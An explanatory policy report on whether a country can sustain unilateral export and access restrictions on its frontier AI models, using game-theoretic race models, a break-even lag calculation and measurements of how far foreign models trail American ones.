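# Can one country restrict its own advanced AI models while foreign developers compete?

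## What is a unilateral restriction on an AI model, and what would count as surviving?

A unilateral restriction on an AI model is a limit that one government places on models under its jurisdiction and that other countries producing such models do not adopt. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, which only a few companies can build. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered one of these companies, Anthropic, to cut off foreign access to its two newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Foreign developers remained free to build and sell their own models. Whether such a rule can last depends on what it limits and what the government wants it to achieve.

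### Weights, access and compute

For practical purposes, an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), or it can post the weights for anyone to download, in which case the model is called open-weight.

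Whether a company offers API access to a model or publishes its weights matters a great deal to a government. A company that offers API access can refuse a customer, log requests and switch the model off, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies already in circulation. According to the summary in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

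Limiting customers to API access does not fully contain a model's abilities either. A customer who never sees the weights can still collect many of the model's answers and train a less capable model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it can transfer part of the stronger model's ability.

Training and running models both take compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips. A company can rent compute in somebody else's data centre instead of owning the chips, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls remote access. Someone who rents compute can train and run their own model, whereas an API customer uses someone else's model. A law that covers one of these services may not cover the other.

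On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term has the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI, so an American text on "super intelligence" from after that date may concern quite ordinary software. Researchers, by contrast, use the term for systems that outdo humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out.

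### Four kinds of restriction

A government can intervene as early as development by forbidding companies to train a certain kind of model. Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague from Texas have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, as researchers define the term, with penalties that Tom's Hardware says are comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Under a development ban, nobody in the country, including the developer, has the model.

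A restriction on release lets a company build a model and use it internally, but bars it from offering the model to customers, domestic or foreign. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. A government test before release is weaker, and becomes a restriction only if someone has the power to block the release. The Trump administration has set up a framework under which the National Security Agency evaluates new models against a secret benchmark, but developers take part voluntarily, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

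A restriction on access by foreigners lets domestic customers keep the model while foreign ones lose it. The June 2026 order was of this kind. Such a restriction depends on who the user is, which makes it awkward to apply, because people reach a model in many ways besides logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, mentions internal company tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts to the restricted model. A foreign contractor who uses one of those tools also has access, perhaps without knowing which model it uses.

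The narrowest kind of restriction covers only the transfer of weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have been the first US export control on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). It applied to certain closed-weight models, whose developers had not published the weights. This kind of control does not affect foreign API customers, because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

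All of these restrictions limit what a country's own developers may make or supply, which exposes those developers to foreign competition. A ban on using foreign models at home limits what residents may use and shelters domestic developers from that competition. A government that blocks development or release may also need such a ban, because residents who cannot get the domestic model will look for a foreign one. The ban would not stop foreigners from building and using their own models. It would add very little to a rule on foreign access or on weights, because the people that rule is meant to shut out are mostly beyond the reach of domestic law.

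### How export control reaches a model

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most controls on civilian technology through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The term covers any shipment or transmission out of the country, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Showing someone a document or talking to them can be a release. The regulations treat a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled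 technical files in a California office, the company has exported them to India. US citizens, US permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains.

For an AI developer, this means that a control on weights also restricts staff. Rozenshtein observes that it could lock out some of the researchers the company needs to fix the fault that worried the government.

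Export controls on AI models have two gaps. The regulations exclude published information and software, so they can do little about weights that a developer has already posted publicly. It is also doubtful that using a model over an API counts as an export, because the customer sends and receives text while the model stays where it is. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software that runs as an online service. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to foreign remote access.

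BIS had taken a similar view of rented compute, advising that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. It changed its position for advanced chips in November 2026 with a rule summarised in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule requires a licence when such chips are bound for a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. API access to somebody else's model remains a separate legal question because the rule is about chips.

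The government could still argue that it has jurisdiction over API access. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item. A model's answer that explains how to build such software might then count as technology. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable, but it supports a control only on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the developer's filters do not block those answers.

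BIS can immediately require a single company to obtain licences by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter specifies which items, destinations or activities now need a licence and how BIS will treat applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. According to Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a company that goes ahead without the licence breaks the regulations. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first, and the letter can apply to items that no rule previously covered. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before issuing its general rule on chip exports to China that October. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so until BIS writes to others or issues a general rule, the company's American competitors are as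 free to offer a comparable model as its foreign competitors are.

### What a restriction is for

Governments usually justify AI controls as a way to keep a capability from adversaries. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, still promised to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) concluded that the administration had kept this aim after abandoning the rule. Whether a control with this aim succeeds depends on what particular states or groups can do. A friendly country can build the same capability without defeating the control, as long as it keeps that capability secure.

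A restriction may instead aim to prevent accidents or misuse anywhere, whoever is responsible. This aim is far harder to achieve, because one careless developer or open-weight release in any country can be enough to defeat it. A rule against foreign access is poorly suited to it, because domestic customers can misuse a model too.

The remaining aim is to preserve a commercial or military lead. President Trump's order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A restriction can serve this aim while foreign developers improve, provided domestic developers improve at least as fast. But a ban on selling a company's best model leaves it with less money to build the next one, and a ban on training the next one makes it fall behind directly.

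A single measure often mixes these aims. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the case for the June 2026 order as stopping a sensitive capability from spreading before it does harm, with the technical argument to follow. The aim could be to keep the capability from adversaries or to prevent misuse in general. An ally having an equally capable foreign model would count as a failure only under the second aim.

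### Three senses of "survive"

A restriction stays in force as long as the government has not repealed, suspended or replaced it. It binds in practice if it changes how the companies under it behave and the people it is meant to exclude cannot easily get round it. It achieves its aim if, depending on the government's goal, the adversary still lacks the capability, the harm has not become more likely elsewhere, or the country still has its lead.

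A restriction can be in force without being binding in practice, as the Diffusion Rule shows. Its clause on model weights covered weights that foreigners had produced abroad using advanced computing equipment subject to US control, as well as later modified versions of those weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The clause was still in the official text of the regulations in August 2026, and BIS moved to rescind the rule formally only that November, about eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

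A restriction can bind a developer without achieving its aim. Suppose a country forbids its leading developer to give foreigners access to a model that can break into 60 out of 100 test networks, while the best foreign model can break into 15. The government wants to keep this ability from a hostile state's hackers, and the developer complies fully, closing every foreign account and guarding the weights. Ten months later, a company in a third country publishes the weights of a model that can break into 58. The restriction is still in force, and it still binds, because the developer turns away foreign customers every day and loses their money. But the hackers have downloaded the foreign model, so access to the restricted one would now let them break into only 2 more of the test networks, compared with 45 more at the start.

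If the government had wanted only ten months to repair its own networks, the same rule with the same history would have been a success. A claim that a restriction has survived therefore needs to include an aim and a date.

### Five ways in which competition can undo a restriction

The foreign company in the invented case replicated the restricted model by building a comparable one of its own. Replication leaves the rule in force and binding but defeats its purpose. How long replication takes is an empirical question. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

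A foreign model can replace a restricted one without being as good. A buyer who wanted the restricted model for translation or routine programming may find a weaker foreign one good enough, in which case the restricting country loses the customer well before it loses its technical lead. The same substitute may be worthless to a military user with one demanding task. Sometimes the substitute is on sale before the restriction begins. According to Loveless, Anthropic argued in its defence in June 2026 that other companies' models already had the ability in question.

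Leakage happens when the restricted model or its capabilities escape the restriction. For example, someone steals the weights, or foreigners use the model through accounts in other people's names. If they use those accounts for distillation, which means training another model on the restricted model's outputs, the leakage leads to something close to replication. Leakage makes the restriction less effective in practice, and a government may be slow to notice because the developer's records can still look compliant.

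Firms and staff can also relocate, because a restriction applies only to those under the government's jurisdiction. A developer may build its next laboratory in a country without such a restriction, and researchers may go to work there. The deemed-export rule gives foreign staff in particular a reason to leave or not to come at all. Rozenshtein expects that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American developers to recruit and keep the foreign talent their position depends on.

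Political pressure at home can get a restriction repealed. Companies that lose sales because of it complain to the government, and their case gets stronger with each customer who leaves for a foreign rival. Several prominent American technology firms publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule, saying it burdened US business without addressing the security concern, though other AI companies supported it. According to Mondaq, the administration that dropped the rule said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. It is hard to know from outside how much the companies' objections influenced that decision, but the government withdrew the rule before foreign competition could test it.

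## Why would foreign competition undo a restriction?

A country that restricts its own AI developers loses sales and influence immediately, while what it gains depends partly on what other governments allow. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, can help show when this is a good reason to abandon a restriction. A simpler calculation of monthly losses and gains then shows how long a restriction must stay effective to be worth imposing.

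### Two governments with the same choice

Suppose two states each have a developer with a new and dangerous model. Each government either restricts its model (R) or leaves the developer free to release it (F), without knowing what the other will do. Each outcome is written with a state's own choice first, so RF means it restricts and the other does not. The tables below give one state's payoffs, and the same tables apply to the other state with its own choice first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

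| Prisoner's dilemma | Other state restricts | Other state releases |
|---|---|---|
| This state restricts | 3 (RR) | 0 (RF) |
| This state releases | 4 (FR) | 1 (FF) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by releasing its models, whatever the other does. A state that releases gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restricts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by restricting. In this case, foreign competition completely undoes the restriction. A promise between the two governments does not help unless somebody can enforce it, because each gains by breaking it.

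States are in this position when being ahead is worth a lot and the harm from a release is modest or falls mostly on others. One example is a model whose main danger is fraud against people in third countries and whose sales would pay for the next generation of models.

| Assurance game | Other state restricts | Other state releases |
|---|---|---|
| This state restricts | 4 (RR) | 0 (RF) |
| This state releases | 3 (FR) | 1 (FF) |

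In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to restrict if the other restricts and to release if the other releases. Joint restriction and joint release are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, a government should restrict if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. But the payoff for restricting alone may be much lower than the 0 assumed here. If it were −4, the government would have to be more than 83 percent sure that the other would restrict.

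This table fits a model whose misuse crosses borders, such as one that helps people make a pathogen, when a single release anywhere causes most of the damage. Neither state then wants the release, but a state that holds back alone suffers the damage and also loses the market. Some heads of AI companies describe their own position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. These answers don't commit either man to anything, and neither runs a government, so they are weak evidence about what states would do.

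| Restriction dominant | Other state restricts | Other state releases |
|---|---|---|
| This state restricts | 4 (RR) | 2 (RF) |
| This state releases | 3 (FR) | 1 (FF) |

In the third game, restricting is better by one point whatever the other state does. This happens when a country's own model harms that country even if foreign models are available, perhaps because it is the best tool that hostile hackers could rent, or because every additional model adds its own risk of an accident. A foreign release still cuts the restricting state's payoff from 4 to 2, but the government has no reason to lift the restriction, because doing so would cut the payoff further, to 1.

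### What decides which game it is

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, derives the first two games from a few quantities. Two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

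Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a harm of c. If the gain is larger than the harm, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The countries then race if the harm to each is 1, but joint caution is stable if the harm to each is 4.

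Countries also choose more than once. In a second version of the model, they choose again each round until somebody develops AGI, and they earn income from current AI in the meantime. If the chance of AGI in any one round is small, these interim earnings matter most. Joint caution can then last even when c is low, provided that both countries earn more from joint caution than from joint acceleration and each would respond to a defection by accelerating permanently. This is less encouraging for a restriction on sales than for one on speed, because a developer that may not sell its model loses the interim earnings that make caution worthwhile.

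*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before a side would do better not to build AI even if its rival holds back. The winner of the race gains W if it keeps control of its AI, and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, both suffer D. If neither builds, nothing changes. Building alone is then unattractive once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the probability is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure would be about right if a decision-maker valued victory as highly as disaster is bad. One commenter objected that this could be the case, because a friendly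 superintelligence could prevent the decision-maker's own death from ageing.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, so a rival that would do more harm by winning cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But such a rival does make the outcome of restricting alone worse, so a government needs more confidence that the rival will also restrict before it restricts its own models.

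Both models assume that a country cannot make the world safer by holding back alone, so the third table can hardly arise. In the RAND model, once the rival accelerates, a country bears the cost c whether or not it accelerates too, so c does not affect its decision. In the LessWrong model, only the first system to arrive can cause the disaster. The post's author accepts in the comments that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause disaster, and that joint restraint would then be the only equilibrium over a range of high probabilities.

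A danger cannot deter a country from racing, however large it is, if the country faces it equally whether it races or abstains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. When the winner gains a sizeable advantage, the players in its model race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw the opposite lesson from similar premises. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control, and the states face a problem of trust that cooperation can solve. The disagreement is partly about whether abstaining reduces any of these dangers. It plausibly reduces the danger of war, since a rival has less reason to attack a country that is not about to overtake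 it.

### A leader that restricts alone

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to work on safety. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but not to zero. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

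Suppose the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. If the states are evenly matched, then under the formulas a joint pause is stable once C exceeds about 1.6, but neither state would pause against a racing rival until C reached about 8.9. If instead one state would win nine times out of ten when both went at the same pace, that state pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1. The weaker state keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.7.

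For any cost between those last two figures, the leader restricts itself, the follower does not, and neither has a reason to change. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The leader's chance of winning falls from 90 to about 67 percent, which it accepts because its own haste is the most likely source of a catastrophe. A large lead makes a unilateral restriction rational even though the foreign competitor keeps going, but as the lead shrinks, the leader must fear catastrophe much more to justify restricting itself.

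The model has only two players, who each choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that restraint would be rational in fewer circumstances if more countries were involved. They also point out that a president who faces an election every four years may not pursue the nation's long-term interest.

### Models of a race in which haste is dangerous

Most of this literature builds on a short technical report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the precipice*. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds instead of ending in disaster.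 Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

More teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely. If no team knows any team's capability, µ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their risk to zero. Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. With µ = 1.5, two teams and maximal enmity, the risk is 25 percent when nobody knows any capabilities, 50 percent when each team knows only its own, and 52 percent when everyone knows everything.

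When capabilities are public, the highest safety level the leading team can adopt without losing the race is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.8, or a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the leader's government then requires complete safety, the second team can win with any safety level below 0.6, and prefers to do so. The chance of disaster doubles to 40 percent, and the restricting country loses the race. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could have adopted complete safety without a government order and still won. In this model, a less careful competitor wins when a restriction requires more safety than the lead allows.

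That result depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research involves luck, so in their model the weaker of two states sometimes wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances more. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

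Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show how much beliefs about a rival can matter. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed the United States that it really was close behind in space, and it sped up its work there too. The researchers chose these few cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot test it.

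Who suffers from carelessness also matters. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), makes unsafe developers faster but has them alone bear the risk, which gives them a reason to be careful. Most later models assume a disaster that harms everyone. Which assumption fits depends on the system a government is considering restricting. A chatbot that gives its users bad advice mainly hurts the country that releases it, whereas a cyberattack tool can do damage anywhere.

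In the most recent models, developers make choices over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while society's ability to handle it safely improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm exceeds what society can handle safely, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as that firm gets further ahead. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

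In the pacing equilibrium, a leader may stop developing while its follower continues. The follower's progress reduces the leader's profit, but it adds no danger until the follower overtakes the leader, because the danger depends only on the most advanced model. The leader therefore has no safety reason to resume just because the follower is catching up. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can see only the models a rival has deployed, because a firm that abandons pacing can then build a longer lead before the other responds.

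*Racing to Ruin*, a July paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can stop only once. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop at a definite point. If they learn of it too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if firms have a substantial fear that the rival is the kind that never stops. Information adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' work because it is about capability, and a firm that knows its rival is nearly as capable has a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the information is that a rival has stopped, which is a reason to stop too. A published government order at least makes the decision to stop visible, though rivals still have to believe that the developers obey it.

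All of these models describe how fast or how carefully someone develops AI, so they fit a ban on development. They imply less about a rule on customers, because a ban on foreign access slows a developer only indirectly, through lost revenue.

### How long must the restriction work?

The games treat a restriction as a single decision, but a foreign developer needs time to produce a substitute. The length of that delay can decide whether a temporary restriction is worth having. Suppose that a restriction lasts T months and that a foreign substitute appears after L months. While there is no substitute, the restriction brings a security benefit of b a month. It costs c a month in lost business for as long as it lasts. It also costs a one-off amount K, because customers learn that a government can cut them off and trust the country's suppliers less. Its total value is

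b × min(T, L) − cT − K,

where min(T, L) is the smaller of the two periods.

Suppose b = 10, c = 4 and K = 18, in whatever unit a government uses to compare security with money. These numbers are only illustrative. The restriction yields a net benefit of 10 − 4 = 6 for each month before the substitute arrives, so it takes 18 / 6 = 3 months to make up for the loss of trust. This is the break-even lag. If the substitute will arrive sooner, the government should not impose the restriction.

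| Case | Lag (L), months | In force (T), months | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule ends when the substitute arrives | 4 | 4 | 40 − 16 − 18 = +6 |
| Substitute arrives too soon | 2 | 2 | 20 − 8 − 18 = −6 |
| Rule stays long after the substitute arrives | 4 | 12 | 40 − 48 − 18 = −26 |
| Restriction cuts a 4-month lag to 2.5 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 − 10 − 18 = −3 |
| Rule always covers a model ahead of foreign ones | renewed | 12 | 120 − 48 − 18 = +54 |

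In the twelve-month case, the restriction does net harm only because it stays in place after month four. Its net benefit by then is 6, and each further month subtracts 4, so the gain is gone halfway through month six. A government that waits until its rule looks useless before starting a review may easily let that month and a half pass.

The loss of trust, K, matters when a government decides whether to impose a restriction, but it hardly affects the decision to lift one, because foreign customers have already seen the government cut them off and lifting the restriction early does not recover K. Suppose a government learns after one month that a substitute will arrive at the end of the second. It should never have imposed the restriction, but it should still keep it for the second month, which brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 4.

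A restriction may also shorten the lag, because foreign buyers who lose access have a reason to pay a local developer, and their governments have a reason to subsidise one. For the restriction to break even, foreign developers must have been at least four months behind to begin with if it shortens the lag by a quarter, and at least six months behind if it halves the lag. The formula leaves out a further loss, since a foreign industry that has grown faster will probably match the next model sooner too. But a restriction can also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, which slows any developer that relied on it.

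The last line of the table assumes that the rule covers only the newest models and stops restricting each one when a foreign substitute appears. If the home developer always has its next model ready by then, the restriction keeps producing its benefit. A lag of two months, which was too short for a single restriction, gives the same +54 over a year if a new model arrives every two months. In this case, whether the home developer stays ahead matters more than how far ahead it is.

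This favourable result holds only if the loss of trust happens once and the lag doesn't shrink. If every new restriction shocked customers as much as the first, a year of three four-month restrictions would be worth 18 instead of 54, and six two-month ones would lose 36. If new models come every four months and the lag shrinks from four months to three, two and then one, the four restrictions provide a total of 10 months of protection instead of 16. Their combined value falls from 78 to 42, even if the government lifts each one on time.

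A rolling restriction also protects only a relative advantage. This suits a government that wants its network defenders to have better tools than foreign attackers, but it does little against a capability that is dangerous in itself. A foreign model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when the restricted American model can do more.

### "If we do not build it, they will"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the usual argument against restraint in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wrote that a country months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently, and that any arms control would be "extremely unstable". According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supported this argument by citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence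 with over 53 billion dollars of investment shortly after prominent researchers had called for a ban.

An announcement like this shows that a rival intends to build something, but it does not give a date, and in the break-even model the value of a restriction depends on the date. If foreign developers already sell a substitute, the restriction in the example loses 18 at once and 4 more every month, so the government should let the developer sell. If they will have one in four months, "they will" is true, but the restriction is still worth 6. In that case "they will" shows only that the restriction's effect is temporary, and the government has to ask whether it can use the four months for something, such as repairing vulnerable software.

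Sometimes a rival's plans depend on what the first country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing overlook this. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a related result for technologies that states deploy before they know how to make them safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The prediction that a rival will go ahead can also be wrong. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American one, and Albert Einstein later said that had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.).

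The restriction may keep some value even if a rival does build the same thing. The formula sets the security benefit to zero once a substitute arrives, but the domestic model may still be cheaper, easier to use or better at the dangerous task. If half the monthly benefit remains, each month after the substitute arrives has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4, so the restriction is worth keeping. Over twelve months with a four-month lag, its value rises from −26 to +14. This is the case in the third payoff table, where a foreign release makes the country worse off but the country still does better by not releasing its own model.

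The argument is strongest when being second does permanent damage. If the first country to have a superintelligence could dominate all the others, a few months' delay might cost far more than c a month, and a government that expected this would have good reason not to hold its developers back. This is a reason to build the model, but not to sell it abroad or publish its weights, which could help the rival catch up. A government that accepts the whole argument can still restrict foreign access, as long as the developer can pay for its next model without foreign customers.

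## How quickly do foreign developers match a restricted model, and can chip controls slow them?

The break-even calculation needs an estimate of the lag, the time before a comparable foreign model appears. Most measurements published in 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. The figure depends heavily on the test, and by summer 2026 Chinese developers had not matched the strongest American models at breaking into computer systems. To lengthen the lag, American AI companies try to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and the US government limits rivals' access to advanced chips.

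### The lag in general ability

Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not foreign models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons gave similar results, because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, but in spring data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly below the best Chinese open-weight model.

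In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

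The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, but the margins of error overlap so much that it may have matched both.

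The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, which suggests that four months is a low estimate. The estimate may also be low, according to Epoch, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because the leading closed developers do not release all of their most capable models.

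Public tests can make a model look better than it is, because its developer can tune it to them or the questions can end up in its training data. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026) reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, also found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it says private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and the hosted versions can perform worse than the originals.

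The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running the weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Its results varied widely by subject. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 75.3 to 81.0 on a public test of software repair, and 41.7 to 78.0 on a test CAISI keeps private, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

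The lag also depends on when it is measured. If a foreign model matches four-month-old American models on the day it is released, and its developer takes six months to produce the next one, the lag grows to ten months just before the successor arrives. Epoch's daily average includes this wait, except where other developers' releases shorten it. Comparing release dates leaves the wait out and gives a shorter lag.

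How long a restriction works before a foreign substitute arrives also depends on when the government imposes it. If foreign developers match a model four months after it goes on sale, and the government restricts it after two, the substitute arrives about two months into the restriction.

### The lag for a dangerous ability

A government that restricts a model because it can attack computer networks needs to know when foreign models will be able to do the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses this question with tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

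AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI then had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was released. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

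AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or could not follow a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results do not show that any of these models could take over a well-protected company.

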